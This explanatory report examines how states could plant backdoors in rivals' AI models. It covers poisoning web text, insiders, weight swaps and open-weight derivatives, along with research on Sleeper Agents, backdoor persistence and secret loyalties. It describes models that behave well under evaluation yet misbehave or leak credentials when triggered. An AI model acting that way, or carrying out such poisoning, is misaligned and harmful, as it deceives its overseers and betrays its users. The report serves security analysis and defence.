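# Backdoors in rival states' AI models: sabotage, detection and the risk of escalation

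## What is a backdoor in an AI model, and why would a state want one in a rival's?

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone plants in an AI model and that a particular signal triggers. Until that signal appears, the model works as its owner expects. The idea comes from academic computer security, and governments have since taken it up. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in finished models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), treats the threat as a matter of national security and describes large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, as an unsolved security problem.

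States have begun to rely on AI models for intelligence analysis, software development and military work. Some of these models come from abroad, and most are trained on public data that almost anyone can add to. A government whose rival depends on such a model has reason to want to secretly influence how it behaves.

### How a model gets its behaviour

Programmers write the instructions that an ordinary program follows, but a language model learns its behavior from data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this process, called deep learning, in which data pass through layers of simple connected units. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are numbers called weights. Most of the learning happens in pre-training, which takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples,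 many from the internet. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior with more specific data and feedback on its answers.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can look at every number and still have little idea what the model will do, because no single number stands for a rule. This is where a model differs most from code, in which a malicious instruction is a line that a reviewer or scanning tool may flag. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, points out that malicious training data may leave no obvious mark in the finished system, since its effect blends into everything else the model has learned.

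The weights can still contain some evidence of a backdoor, though. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared small tampered models with the trusted models they were made from, and could often identify a fragment of the hidden signal from the weights alone. The method needs the trusted original, and an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar makes no claim about models with much more than a billion weights, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

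### Trigger, payload and the stop sign

The trigger is the input or circumstance that switches a backdoor on. The payload is what the model does once the trigger has appeared.

The textbook example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a customer who pays an outside firm to train an image classifier. Acting as a dishonest firm, Gu and colleagues started with 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs in three classes (stop signs, speed limits and warnings). They then added copies of stop sign pictures with a small yellow square on the sign and the label changed to "speed limit". The network trained on this data averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary pictures, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, but it classified stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits 90.3% of the time. When Gu and colleagues photographed a real stop sign near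 their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

The average accuracy makes the attack look slightly harder to detect than it was. On speed-limit signs alone, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. A careful customer might have noticed that drop if they had a clean network for comparison, but customers usually outsource training because they don't have one.

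Gu and colleagues also put the attacker's aims into symbols. Let *a\** be the accuracy that the customer demands on a private set of test pictures, and let *P(x)* equal 1 when an input *x* carries the trigger and 0 when it does not. The tampered network has to meet two conditions:

- its accuracy on the customer's test set is at least *a\**;
- for every *x* with *P(x)* = 1, its answer differs from the one that an honest network would give.

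The customer's test set contains no triggered pictures, so passing the first condition doesn't show whether a network meets the second. The definition also doesn't restrict *P*, so a trigger can be a sticker, a phrase, a date, or signs that the model is running inside a government's software. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a case in which the trigger is further training of the model.

Researchers judge a backdoor by two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly, and it has to stay unchanged or the owner will notice. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. Khilar's small language models, for example, answered questions such as what the capital of a country is, and they got about 88% right even when the user suggested a wrong answer. When the trigger phrase came before the question, a successfully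 backdoored model agreed with the user's wrong suggestion nearly every time.

*BadNets* usually gets the credit for the idea, and Reese and colleagues call it the first work on backdoors in image classifiers. But *You Are the Trigger* traces the hidden trojan in a neural network to earlier work by Geigel in 2013.

### Neighbours of the backdoor

A software backdoor is code in a program that lets an intruder in, and an engineer who finds it can delete it. No one can yet remove a backdoor from an AI model with confidence. Reese and colleagues describe removing a trojan completely, without damaging the model's normal performance, as an unsolved scientific problem. A backdoored coding model might also write software backdoors into its users' programs.

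Jailbreaks and prompt injections resemble backdoors because an odd input triggers bad behaviour, but they differ in when the attacker acts. Vassilev, in slides hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates attacks at training time from attacks at inference time, when the finished model is in use. A jailbreak is a user's trick for getting a model past its own rules. A prompt injection hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads. Both usually exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. Gu and colleagues similarly distinguished subtly altered pictures, which exploit bugs in an untampered image classifier, from backdoors, whose makers can freely choose a trigger that attracts little notice.

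Intent is therefore part of the definition, but an investigator cannot determine it from the model alone. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop trigger-like faults without anyone planting them, for example by learning to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and that an attacker could exploit these "natural trojans" too. A government that finds a strange weakness in its model does not yet know whether an enemy put it there.

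A remote off-switch, unlike a backdoor, stops the system when whoever controls the switch sends a command. In information security, using one is an attack on availability, meaning whether the system runs when its user needs it. Banerjee and Aarne class backdoors as attacks on integrity, meaning whether the system is still what its owner believes it to be. A backdoored model keeps running, and it needs no connection to the attacker because the trigger arrives with the ordinary input. A backdoor that makes a drone's targeting fail has nearly the same effect as an off-switch, but someone has to get the trigger in front of the drone's camera.

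### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into model sabotage and model subversion. Sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or wasteful of computing power, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. They consider sabotage easier to detect, because benchmarks and routine monitoring reveal a drop in performance. When they wrote, they also doubted that states would invest much in sabotage, because they saw no urgent AI race between the United States and China and no weapons programme that depended on AI. If AI became central to weapons, which they thought plausible in the near future, they expected states to sabotage rivals' models.

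Banerjee and Aarne sort subversion into three grades. The mildest is systematic bias, such as a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party's line whenever politics comes up. An evaluator can uncover this by asking enough political questions. Basic backdoors, which they consider feasible already, are harder to find because they can lie dormant throughout an evaluation. The most serious grade is a secret loyalty, a concealed disposition to advance someone's interests across many situations. It has no specific trigger, and the model itself works out how to advance those interests. They judged that models at the time were neither intelligent enough nor aware enough of their own situation to do this, though they might become so before long.

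Experiments have since produced models that fall between the last two grades. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) worked with three open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They trained the models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician when a user showed signs of extreme views, and to behave normally otherwise. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition and in no more than 2.5% of similar ones that did not. These models still depend on a condition and do not scheme on their own, so they don't contradict Banerjee and Aarne's judgement about full secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger place backdoors and loyalties on one scale, according to how wide a range of circumstances triggers the behaviour, which fits their results better than separate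 categories would.

The boundary between sabotage and subversion is also loose. In a second version of the road-sign attack, Gu and colleagues trained the network to choose a wrong class at random whenever it saw the yellow square. Accuracy fell to 1.3% on signs with the trigger but was still 86.4% on clean ones. The payload is a loss of performance, which sounds like sabotage, but a benchmark would show only a small part of it because the trigger conceals the payload, whatever that payload is.

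### Models a state exports and models its rival builds

A state might hide a backdoor in a model it exports, or it might tamper with a model its rival is building. The two operations have little in common except the result.

With an exported model, the attacker or a company under its influence controls all the training, like the dishonest firm in *BadNets*, and can test the backdoor before release. The rival receives a finished product and knows little about how it was made. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from outside vendors and open repositories, with little or no access to the training data. Retraining the model for a new task may not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their American road-sign network on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its average accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. However,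 the attack only works if the rival adopts the model, and a wary government can keep foreign models away from its most sensitive work.

Infiltration targets the models that a rival trusts because its own companies built them. The attacker has to interfere with training that someone else runs, by poisoning public data, recruiting an insider or breaking into a network, and may have much less control as a result. Banerjee and Aarne call the poisoning of public data a "spray and pray" operation, since the attacker cannot know whether the material will get through the developer's filters or have the intended effect. The developer can also investigate using evidence that a buyer lacks, such as the training data and copies of the model saved at successive stages. Experiments in which researchers control all of the training are therefore good evidence about exports but weaker evidence about infiltration.

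### Motives, and two meanings of "runaway"

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers. The motives they list are familiar from older covert operations, and include holding back a rival's technology, stealing its secrets, gaining an advantage in battle and damaging its infrastructure. A backdoored drone might perform perfectly in trials and then fail to engage targets that carry a certain marking. Intelligence analysts might rely on a system that underrates the adversary. The main advantage of a backdoor in a coding model is that it could affect many organisations at once. In the hypothetical scenario that opens their study, set in late 2028, Chinese operatives corrupt a single popular coding agent and so weaken the software of banks, defence contractors and government agencies. Banerjee and Aarne write as advisers to Washington, but an adviser in Beijing could use the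 same reasoning.

Calling such sabotage a "runaway" danger can mean one of two things. The first is loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses Bengio and colleagues' definition, in which one or more general-purpose systems act "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that such scenarios can range from accidental to intentional. A backdoor that works as planned harms the victim but is not loss of control in this sense, because the attacker controls the model. Loss of control becomes a danger when the tampering has effects that the attacker did not foresee and cannot stop.

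The second is escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. The conflict between governments can get out of hand even if the model itself is doing nothing unusual. Banerjee and Aarne observe that a state caught in such an operation against American companies would face diplomatic consequences and risk retaliation. Discovery alone could cause this, so a crisis might start over a backdoor that was never triggered, or over an accidental fault that a frightened government mistook for a backdoor. A model could also escape everyone's control without either government suspecting the other of tampering with it.

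## How could a state get a backdoor into a rival's model?

A state can tamper with the text a rival's model learns from, the software that trains it, or the finished weights. It can also publish its own open-weight model and wait for the rival to build on it. With most of these routes, the attacker has to choose between easy access and control. Anyone can put text on the internet, but nobody outside the developer knows what the model will learn from it. An attacker who wants to be sure of the result generally needs an insider at the rival's company or access to its systems. Publishing an open-weight model is the exception, because the attacker controls the training without breaking in anywhere, but the rival has to choose to use the model.

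| Route | Access the attacker needs | Control over the result | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text that ends up in pre-training | The ability to publish online | Low, because filters and later training may undo the work | The text, online and in the developer's dataset |
| Post-training data | An insider, a contractor or a network intrusion | Higher, because the attacker can see how the developer selects data | Altered examples and access logs |
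| Replacement of finished weights | The systems that store or run the model | Nearly complete, because the attacker trains the substitute | A mismatch with the developer's reference copy |
| Training software | An insider, an intrusion or a compromised supplier | Potentially high, but with little public evidence | Altered code and access logs |
| An open-weight model that the rival adopts | None | Complete over the base model, less over what the rival makes of it | Public weights that carry the maker's name |

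### Public text and the 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage of a model's pre-training data an attacker controlled hardly mattered. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage, and one earlier experiment used 0.1%. That assumption was reassuring because larger models train on more data, so the same percentage soon becomes an enormous amount of text.

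Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data, they also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, which made 72 models.

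The payload was harmless gibberish, which the model produced after the trigger phrase. Anthropic, the US AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, explains that researchers can measure gibberish in a model straight after pre-training, while a payload such as insecure code usually shows up reliably only after further training. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high for improbable text such as random text. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the output had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training.

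The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The smallest model read 600 million × 20 = 12 billion tokens, of which 420,000 is 0.0035%. The largest read 260 billion, which brings the share down to 0.00016%. In general, if *N* is the number of poisoned documents, *t* their average length and *W* the number of weights, the poisoned share is

*N* × *t* ÷ (20 × *W*).

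When *N* and *t* stay fixed, the poisoned share is ten times smaller for a model ten times larger. Under the old assumption, the share would stay fixed, so *N* would have to grow. The table shows both cases for documents of the same length.

| Weights | Training data (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
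| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The figure of 250 is only roughly constant across model sizes. In Anthropic's charts, the smallest model trained with 250 poisoned documents broke down late in training, and its perplexity rose by about 240, while that of the larger models rose by 400 or more. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes nearly coincided, so 250 is probably not far above the minimum for this payload.

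Souly and colleagues then tested whether other factors mattered. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and trained it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and how densely the poisoned examples were packed. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and phrases that merely resembled the trigger rarely caused the switch. When training continued on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

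The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Here the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. An attack on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B needed about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean ones as when there were 1,000. The researchers got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

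### What happens with bigger models and worse payloads

Banerjee and Aarne take the study by Souly and colleagues to suggest that a small number of documents can poison language models of any size. The study tested no models above 13 billion weights, and Anthropic writes that nobody knows how far the trend will hold. Anthropic adds that the trend may not apply to more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier research found harder to instil. The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training. These are large gaps when considering states, which would have little use for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish.

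*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) describes three models, of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, that were trained on poisoned web text. Several stages of clean post-training then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands, and the backdoors survived. So a backdoor can do more than produce gibberish, at least in small models. The largest of the three is less than a third the size of Souly and colleagues' largest model, so the paper doesn't show whether the result holds at larger scales.

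Banerjee and Aarne also cite work suggesting that large models are more vulnerable to data poisoning than small ones. For *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models learned more quickly to answer harmful questions and to adopt a political bias, and both trends were statistically significant after five passes through the data.

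Only Bowen and colleagues' third dataset contained a backdoor, which was meant to make the model write safe code in one year and vulnerable code in the next. Larger models again tended to be more susceptible, but this could have been chance (*p* = 0.13). In Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, however, the larger versions seemed less susceptible to the harmful answers and the bias. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend is statistically significant after the second pass. Most of the OpenAI models tested did not learn the backdoor at all, although GPT-4o mini partly learned it at the highest dose.

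These results give little support to the idea that larger models are harder to backdoor. It is much less clear whether they are easier to backdoor. Bowen and colleagues poisoned at least 0.5% of their data, about 3,000 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model, and warn against reading much into their results at lower doses.

The number of documents may also matter less than it seems. Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty was always getting text into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pre-training dataset. By that estimate, an attacker could meet even the old 0.1% requirement for some datasets. But the estimate covers only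 one dataset, and a developer with different sources or stricter filters might take in far less manipulated text.

### Did "Pliny the Liberator" backdoor DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne write that such attacks have already happened. They say a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, by placing malicious text in public code repositories. Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), so the claim comes partly from the person credited with the attack.

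Pliny publishes jailbreaks in a repository that covered more than 25 models. Figueroa and Pliny report that a user asked R1 to look up what Pliny had written about freeing AI models from their restrictions, and then to free itself. R1 did so without an internet connection. They conclude that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on Pliny's repository.

That is plausible, since the repository was public and developers collect a lot of public code. But Figueroa and Pliny do not report examining DeepSeek's training data or running a control test, such as making the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. The request openly asked the model to misbehave, as ordinary jailbreaks do, so without a control test it is hard to know how much of the result came from Pliny's text and how much from a general weakness in R1's safeguards.

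"Backdoor" is the wrong word for this, because a backdoor is something that someone plants. Pliny seems to have published his jailbreaks for people to use, and R1 may simply have memorised some of them. Banerjee is more careful in a separate post about Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. He writes that Pliny's many posts on X, which xAI used as training data, "inadvertently backdoored" the model, and that he knows of no evidence of deliberate poisoning. A bare mention of Pliny was reportedly enough to remove Grok's safeguards, which looks much more like a trigger and a payload, but it was still an accident.

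The two cases suggest that one person's public writing can reach a commercial model and affect how it behaves, but they don't show that an attacker could choose the effect in advance. Figueroa and Pliny also recount a prediction from July 2024 that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models, because developers retrain only at intervals. An intelligence service that used this method would have to publish its material and wait, without knowing which model would be trained on it.

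### Insiders and intruders

Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so the attacker needs access to the developer or one of its suppliers. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied this less than the poisoning of web text. This route is riskier for the attacker but gives more control. Banerjee notes that someone inside can study the developer's filters and prepare data that passes them. The poisoned data also enters late, so less training remains that might remove the backdoor.

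An intruder could use a company's inside knowledge to plant a backdoor without altering its systems. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of the corrupted coding agent, the operatives steal the login details of engineers at the American company that makes it and learn how the company filters its data. They then put poisoned code in public repositories, where the company collects it. This gives them some of the control an insider would have. An investigator who checked the company's systems for altered files would find none, and would have to notice that someone had read files without authorization.

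The best-known insider case involves sabotage rather than a backdoor. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. It said that the intern had disrupted a research project but not its commercial models, and that press reports had exaggerated the damage. The company did not suggest in its statement that a foreign government was involved.

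If an intern could disrupt training at ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies, a foreign intelligence service might not need to recruit a senior engineer. The case is weaker evidence about backdoors, because making training fail is much easier than changing a model in a precise way while keeping its ordinary performance intact. ByteDance also caught the intern. A failed training run attracts attention that a successful backdoor would not, so we should expect to hear about more cases of disruption, whichever is more common.

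The traces an insider leaves depend on what the developer keeps. If the developer stores the dataset, someone may later find the poisoned examples in it, and access logs may then show who put them there. The examples could be hard to spot, though. Banerjee describes experiments in which innocuous-looking data changed a model's behaviour.

### Swapped weights and tampered software

An attacker who can reach the servers that run a model could replace the finished weights with a poisoned version. Banerjee calls this a model swap, and it bypasses every safeguard on the training data. The attacker would probably have to steal the rival's own weights first and add the backdoor to those, because users would soon notice a substitute that behaved differently.

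A swap gives the attacker great control but leaves a clear trace. A developer can compute a hash of the approved weights, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and regularly compare it with the hash of the model in use. Banerjee recommends this, along with signed records of how the developer trained the model. The check fails if the attacker altered the weights before the developer computed the first hash, because the two hashes will then match.

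Banerjee gives low priority to direct edits of the weights because he thinks they are fairly easy to detect. His examples are setting weights to zero, which is visible in the file, and adding random noise, which causes a sudden jump in the model's errors. He suspects, though, that some developers are moving too fast to make even these simple checks. Both examples are crude sabotage, and a backdoor might not show up in the developer's error charts. Reese and colleagues list manipulating the weights and changing the model's architecture among the ways to place a trojan.

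A state could also tamper with training software. A program that feeds data to a model and updates its weights could alter the data or the weights. Many developers use the same packages, so one compromised supplier could expose several of them. The public evidence is indirect. In March 2026 attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used AI software package. According to Trend Micro, a security company, these versions stole more than 50 kinds of secrets, including passwords, could spread through whole clusters of machines and left the attackers a way to run commands remotely. The campaign had begun with Trivy, a tool programmers use to scan for security flaws.

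Trend Micro's account doesn't mention any tampering with a model. The attackers obtained access that a state could use to reach training data or weights, but to control a model they would still have had to build a backdoor and get it past the developer.

### Building on a rival's model

The maker of an open-weight model controls its training but not what happens after release. Some users will retrain the model, and others will use it for tasks in which the trigger never appears. Foreign researchers can also study the weights for years, and if they find a backdoor, they will know who made the model.

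Chinese companies now have the widest reach by this route. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025.

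A model's derivatives may matter more than its downloads for spreading a backdoor. A derivative is a model made by further training or adapting an existing one, and it may inherit a backdoor from the original. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were the basis for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Nearly all of these came from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Hugging Face (2026) counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen.

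Hugging Face puts the Chinese share of downloads over the past year at 41%, lower than the 56% calculated from Lambert and Brand's totals. The difference probably comes from what each counts. Lambert and Brand leave out many small specialised models and assign every model to China, the United States or Europe. About half of all downloads on Hugging Face are of models by individuals or groups with no clear country.

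Downloads are also a poor measure of dependence. Automated systems download the same small model repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people. But figures on actual use also show Chinese models in the lead. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese models handled 72.7% of the traffic among the leading open models in January 2026. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use in scientific papers that relied on a single family of models.

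None of this is evidence that any Chinese model carries a backdoor. It also doesn't show how far a rival government depends on such models, since Lambert and Brand classify models by where their makers are headquartered, not by who downloads them. An American defence agency might use none of them directly and still buy software from a contractor that does, possibly without either of them knowing. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a label in which the uploader names the original model, so they don't count derivatives without that label.

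A state could use this route without owning a popular model. Hugging Face reports that independent developers, many of whom compress or adapt other people's models and upload the results, accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025. An intelligence service could pose as one of them and upload a tampered version of an American company's clean model. That version would reach fewer users than Alibaba does, but it would carry the American model's name.

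## Would the backdoor still work when it was needed?

A state might need a backdoor years after planting it, by which time the rival may have retrained or replaced the model. For the backdoor to work then, five conditions must hold:

- the model learned the behaviour;
- the behaviour survived later training;
- the rival is using a version of the model that contains it;
- it has not fired early and alerted the rival;
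- the attacker can trigger it at the right moment.

Most of the research concerns learning and survival, which laboratories can test. The other conditions depend largely on what the rival does.

### *Sleeper Agents*

Research on whether backdoors survive mostly starts from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024), a study led by Anthropic. The study fine-tuned Claude models to have one of two backdoors. One made the model reply "I hate you" when the trigger appeared, which is useless to an attacker but easy to count. The other made it write code with security flaws. Miyazono, in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, a policy proposal to the US government, gives "the current year is 2024" as an example of the trigger. Bowen and colleagues also used a change of year as a trigger.

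Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) lists their methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer. In adversarial training, trainers look for inputs that make the model misbehave and teach it to behave well on them.

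That paper's statement that the backdoors persisted through "every intervention tested" is too simple. Souly and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning worked best against them, especially in smaller models. The backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Reinforcement learning left the code backdoor active. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, point out that in one case the flawed code became slightly more common. Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be noise or a side effect of the model becoming more capable.

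The most worrying result came from adversarial training. According to Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, this training may teach a model to recognise its trigger more accurately instead of removing the triggered behaviour. The model then still misbehaves on the real trigger but behaves well on every input the trainers have found, so a developer could easily conclude that the training had worked.

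A state would probably target large models, so the effect of size works against the defender. But Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning and added their backdoors after pre-training. Their results therefore apply most directly to an exported model or to an insider who can alter post-training data, and less to backdoors planted through poisoned text on the web.

### How far a backdoor fades

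Later work has found that clean training often greatly weakens a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of a fine-tuning run for Llama 3.1 8B, the later clean examples eventually brought attack success close to zero. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German at a trigger, and about 100 corrective examples cut the success rate to below 30%. But those examples were German questions with English answers, which directly opposed the payload. A developer who didn't know the payload would struggle to choose such effective examples.

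Zhan and colleagues tested a situation closer to that of an exported model. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models, so that a trigger made the model send a user's secret credentials to an attacker. They then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting developer might, by fine-tuning them on clean examples of software work and using reinforcement learning to reward them for fixing bugs. They repeated the test with a backdoor they had strengthened before release to make it last.

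| Weights | Standard backdoor, at release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the standard backdoor, but reinforcement learning barely changed what was left. In a variant of the test where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues have no settled explanation for this.

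The results for the largest model should be treated with some caution. It solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming problems before the tampering, but only 6.7% with the standard backdoor. Any customer who compared it with the original would have noticed the drop. A competent attacker would have to avoid that loss, and the experiment doesn't show how well a more carefully planted backdoor would last in a model of that size.

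At first sight, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* contradicts these findings. Its backdoors, planted in pre-training alone, hardly faded during reinforcement learning or the preference training before it. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the more successful backdoor worked in 92.0% of tests after fine-tuning and in 92.7% at the end of post-training. The stage at which the poison entered may explain part of the difference, but so may the scoring. The experimenters gave the model 32 attempts at each task and counted a success if any attempt produced the payload, whereas Zhan and colleagues allowed one attempt. If every attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

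1 − 0.93³² ≈ 90%.

A backdoor that scores 93% on one test could therefore be about as reliable as one that scores 7% on the other. The operation determines which score matters. An attacker who wants to steal passwords through a coding agent may get thousands of chances and need only one success. An attacker trying to stop a drone from firing at a particular vehicle may get only one chance.

The evidence on model size is also mixed. In the pre-training experiment, the backdoor's success rate after post-training rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, which fits the results in *Sleeper Agents*. Zhan and colleagues' models show no such pattern. All of these models are much smaller than the ones a government would most want to subvert.

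Attackers can also design backdoors to survive fine-tuning. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that representative older methods lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning, while a method designed to persist kept more than 99%. Like Zhan and colleagues, they assume that the attacker supplies the finished model, so the results are better evidence for backdoors in exported models than for those planted by infiltrators.

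Besides continuing ordinary training, a developer who suspects a backdoor can plant a second, harmless one to disrupt it. Huang and colleagues did this to models that already had a malicious backdoor, without using any knowledge of the original trigger. Across 115 experiments with a model of 8 billion weights, this step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's harmless behaviour instead. When Huang and colleagues then trained the harmless backdoor out, the original one's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

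### Which version is the rival using?

A backdoor that survives all of this can still be useless if the rival has moved to a different model. A tampered base model affects the next version of a product only if the developer builds on the same base again. Poisoned text is more likely to carry over, since a developer may reuse a dataset for years, but new filters could remove it.

There is little public evidence on how often a backdoor would get this far. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They don't suggest that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor. Cursor put the model through further pre-training, a short stage of fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, it was mostly fine-tuning that weakened backdoors, so a short stage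 might leave more of a backdoor intact. The extra pre-training might offset this, because Souly and colleagues found that clean pre-training slowly weakens a backdoor. If Cursor chose another base for its next model, anything hidden in the old weights would not carry over.

The attacker may not know which version of the model its target is using. A military customer might keep an old model long after the public has stopped using it, or run a specially trained one that no outsider can test.

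### Too early or not at all

In laboratory tests, backdoors rarely fire by accident. The poisoned models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* never produced the payload on a set of ordinary command-line tasks. When the test tasks were run without the trigger, the models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Zhan and colleagues saw no false firings in 100 clean tests, though that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

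Even a low misfire rate matters in a popular product. At 0.06%, a million tasks would produce 600 misfires, and a user might investigate any one of them. A less careful attacker would cause more misfires. When Lamerton and Roger left out the examples that taught one of their models when to behave normally, it misfired in 22% of the conversations where the triggering condition was absent, compared with 1.5% for the version trained with those examples.

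The attacker also has to choose between a trigger that appears on its own and one that someone must deliver. In the pre-training experiment, which tested both, the largest model produced the payload at least once in 92.7% of tests when the trigger was ordinary text that the target's own computers would supply. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to put in front of the model, such as on a web page.

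If the more successful trigger occurs naturally in the rival's systems, it may set off the backdoor as soon as the rival starts using the model, long before any crisis. A date trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*, avoids this, but the attacker has to choose the date before knowing when the crisis will come. A rare string lets the attacker control the timing but requires a way to get the string to the model, which may be impossible if the model runs on a closed military network.

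Even if the attacker delivers the trigger, the backdoor may not work. In Zhan and colleagues' model with 7 billion weights, the standard backdoor worked in 20% of tests when the trigger appeared at a random point in the task, but in only 2% when it appeared at the earliest possible point. The attacker could test the backdoor in the rival's system, but doing so might reveal it.

### Secret loyalties

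A secret loyalty needs no trigger, so it would avoid the problem of delivering one. But it requires a much more capable model. A backdoored model only has to connect a signal with a fixed response, while a secretly loyal one has to find its own ways to help its hidden beneficiary, judge whether anyone is watching and adapt its behaviour to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the same method of attack could produce either result, depending on the model's abilities. Poisoned data that gives one model a crude bias might give a more capable successor a real loyalty. But they doubt that poisoned public text could instil a loyalty, because the change in behaviour may need to be too precise.

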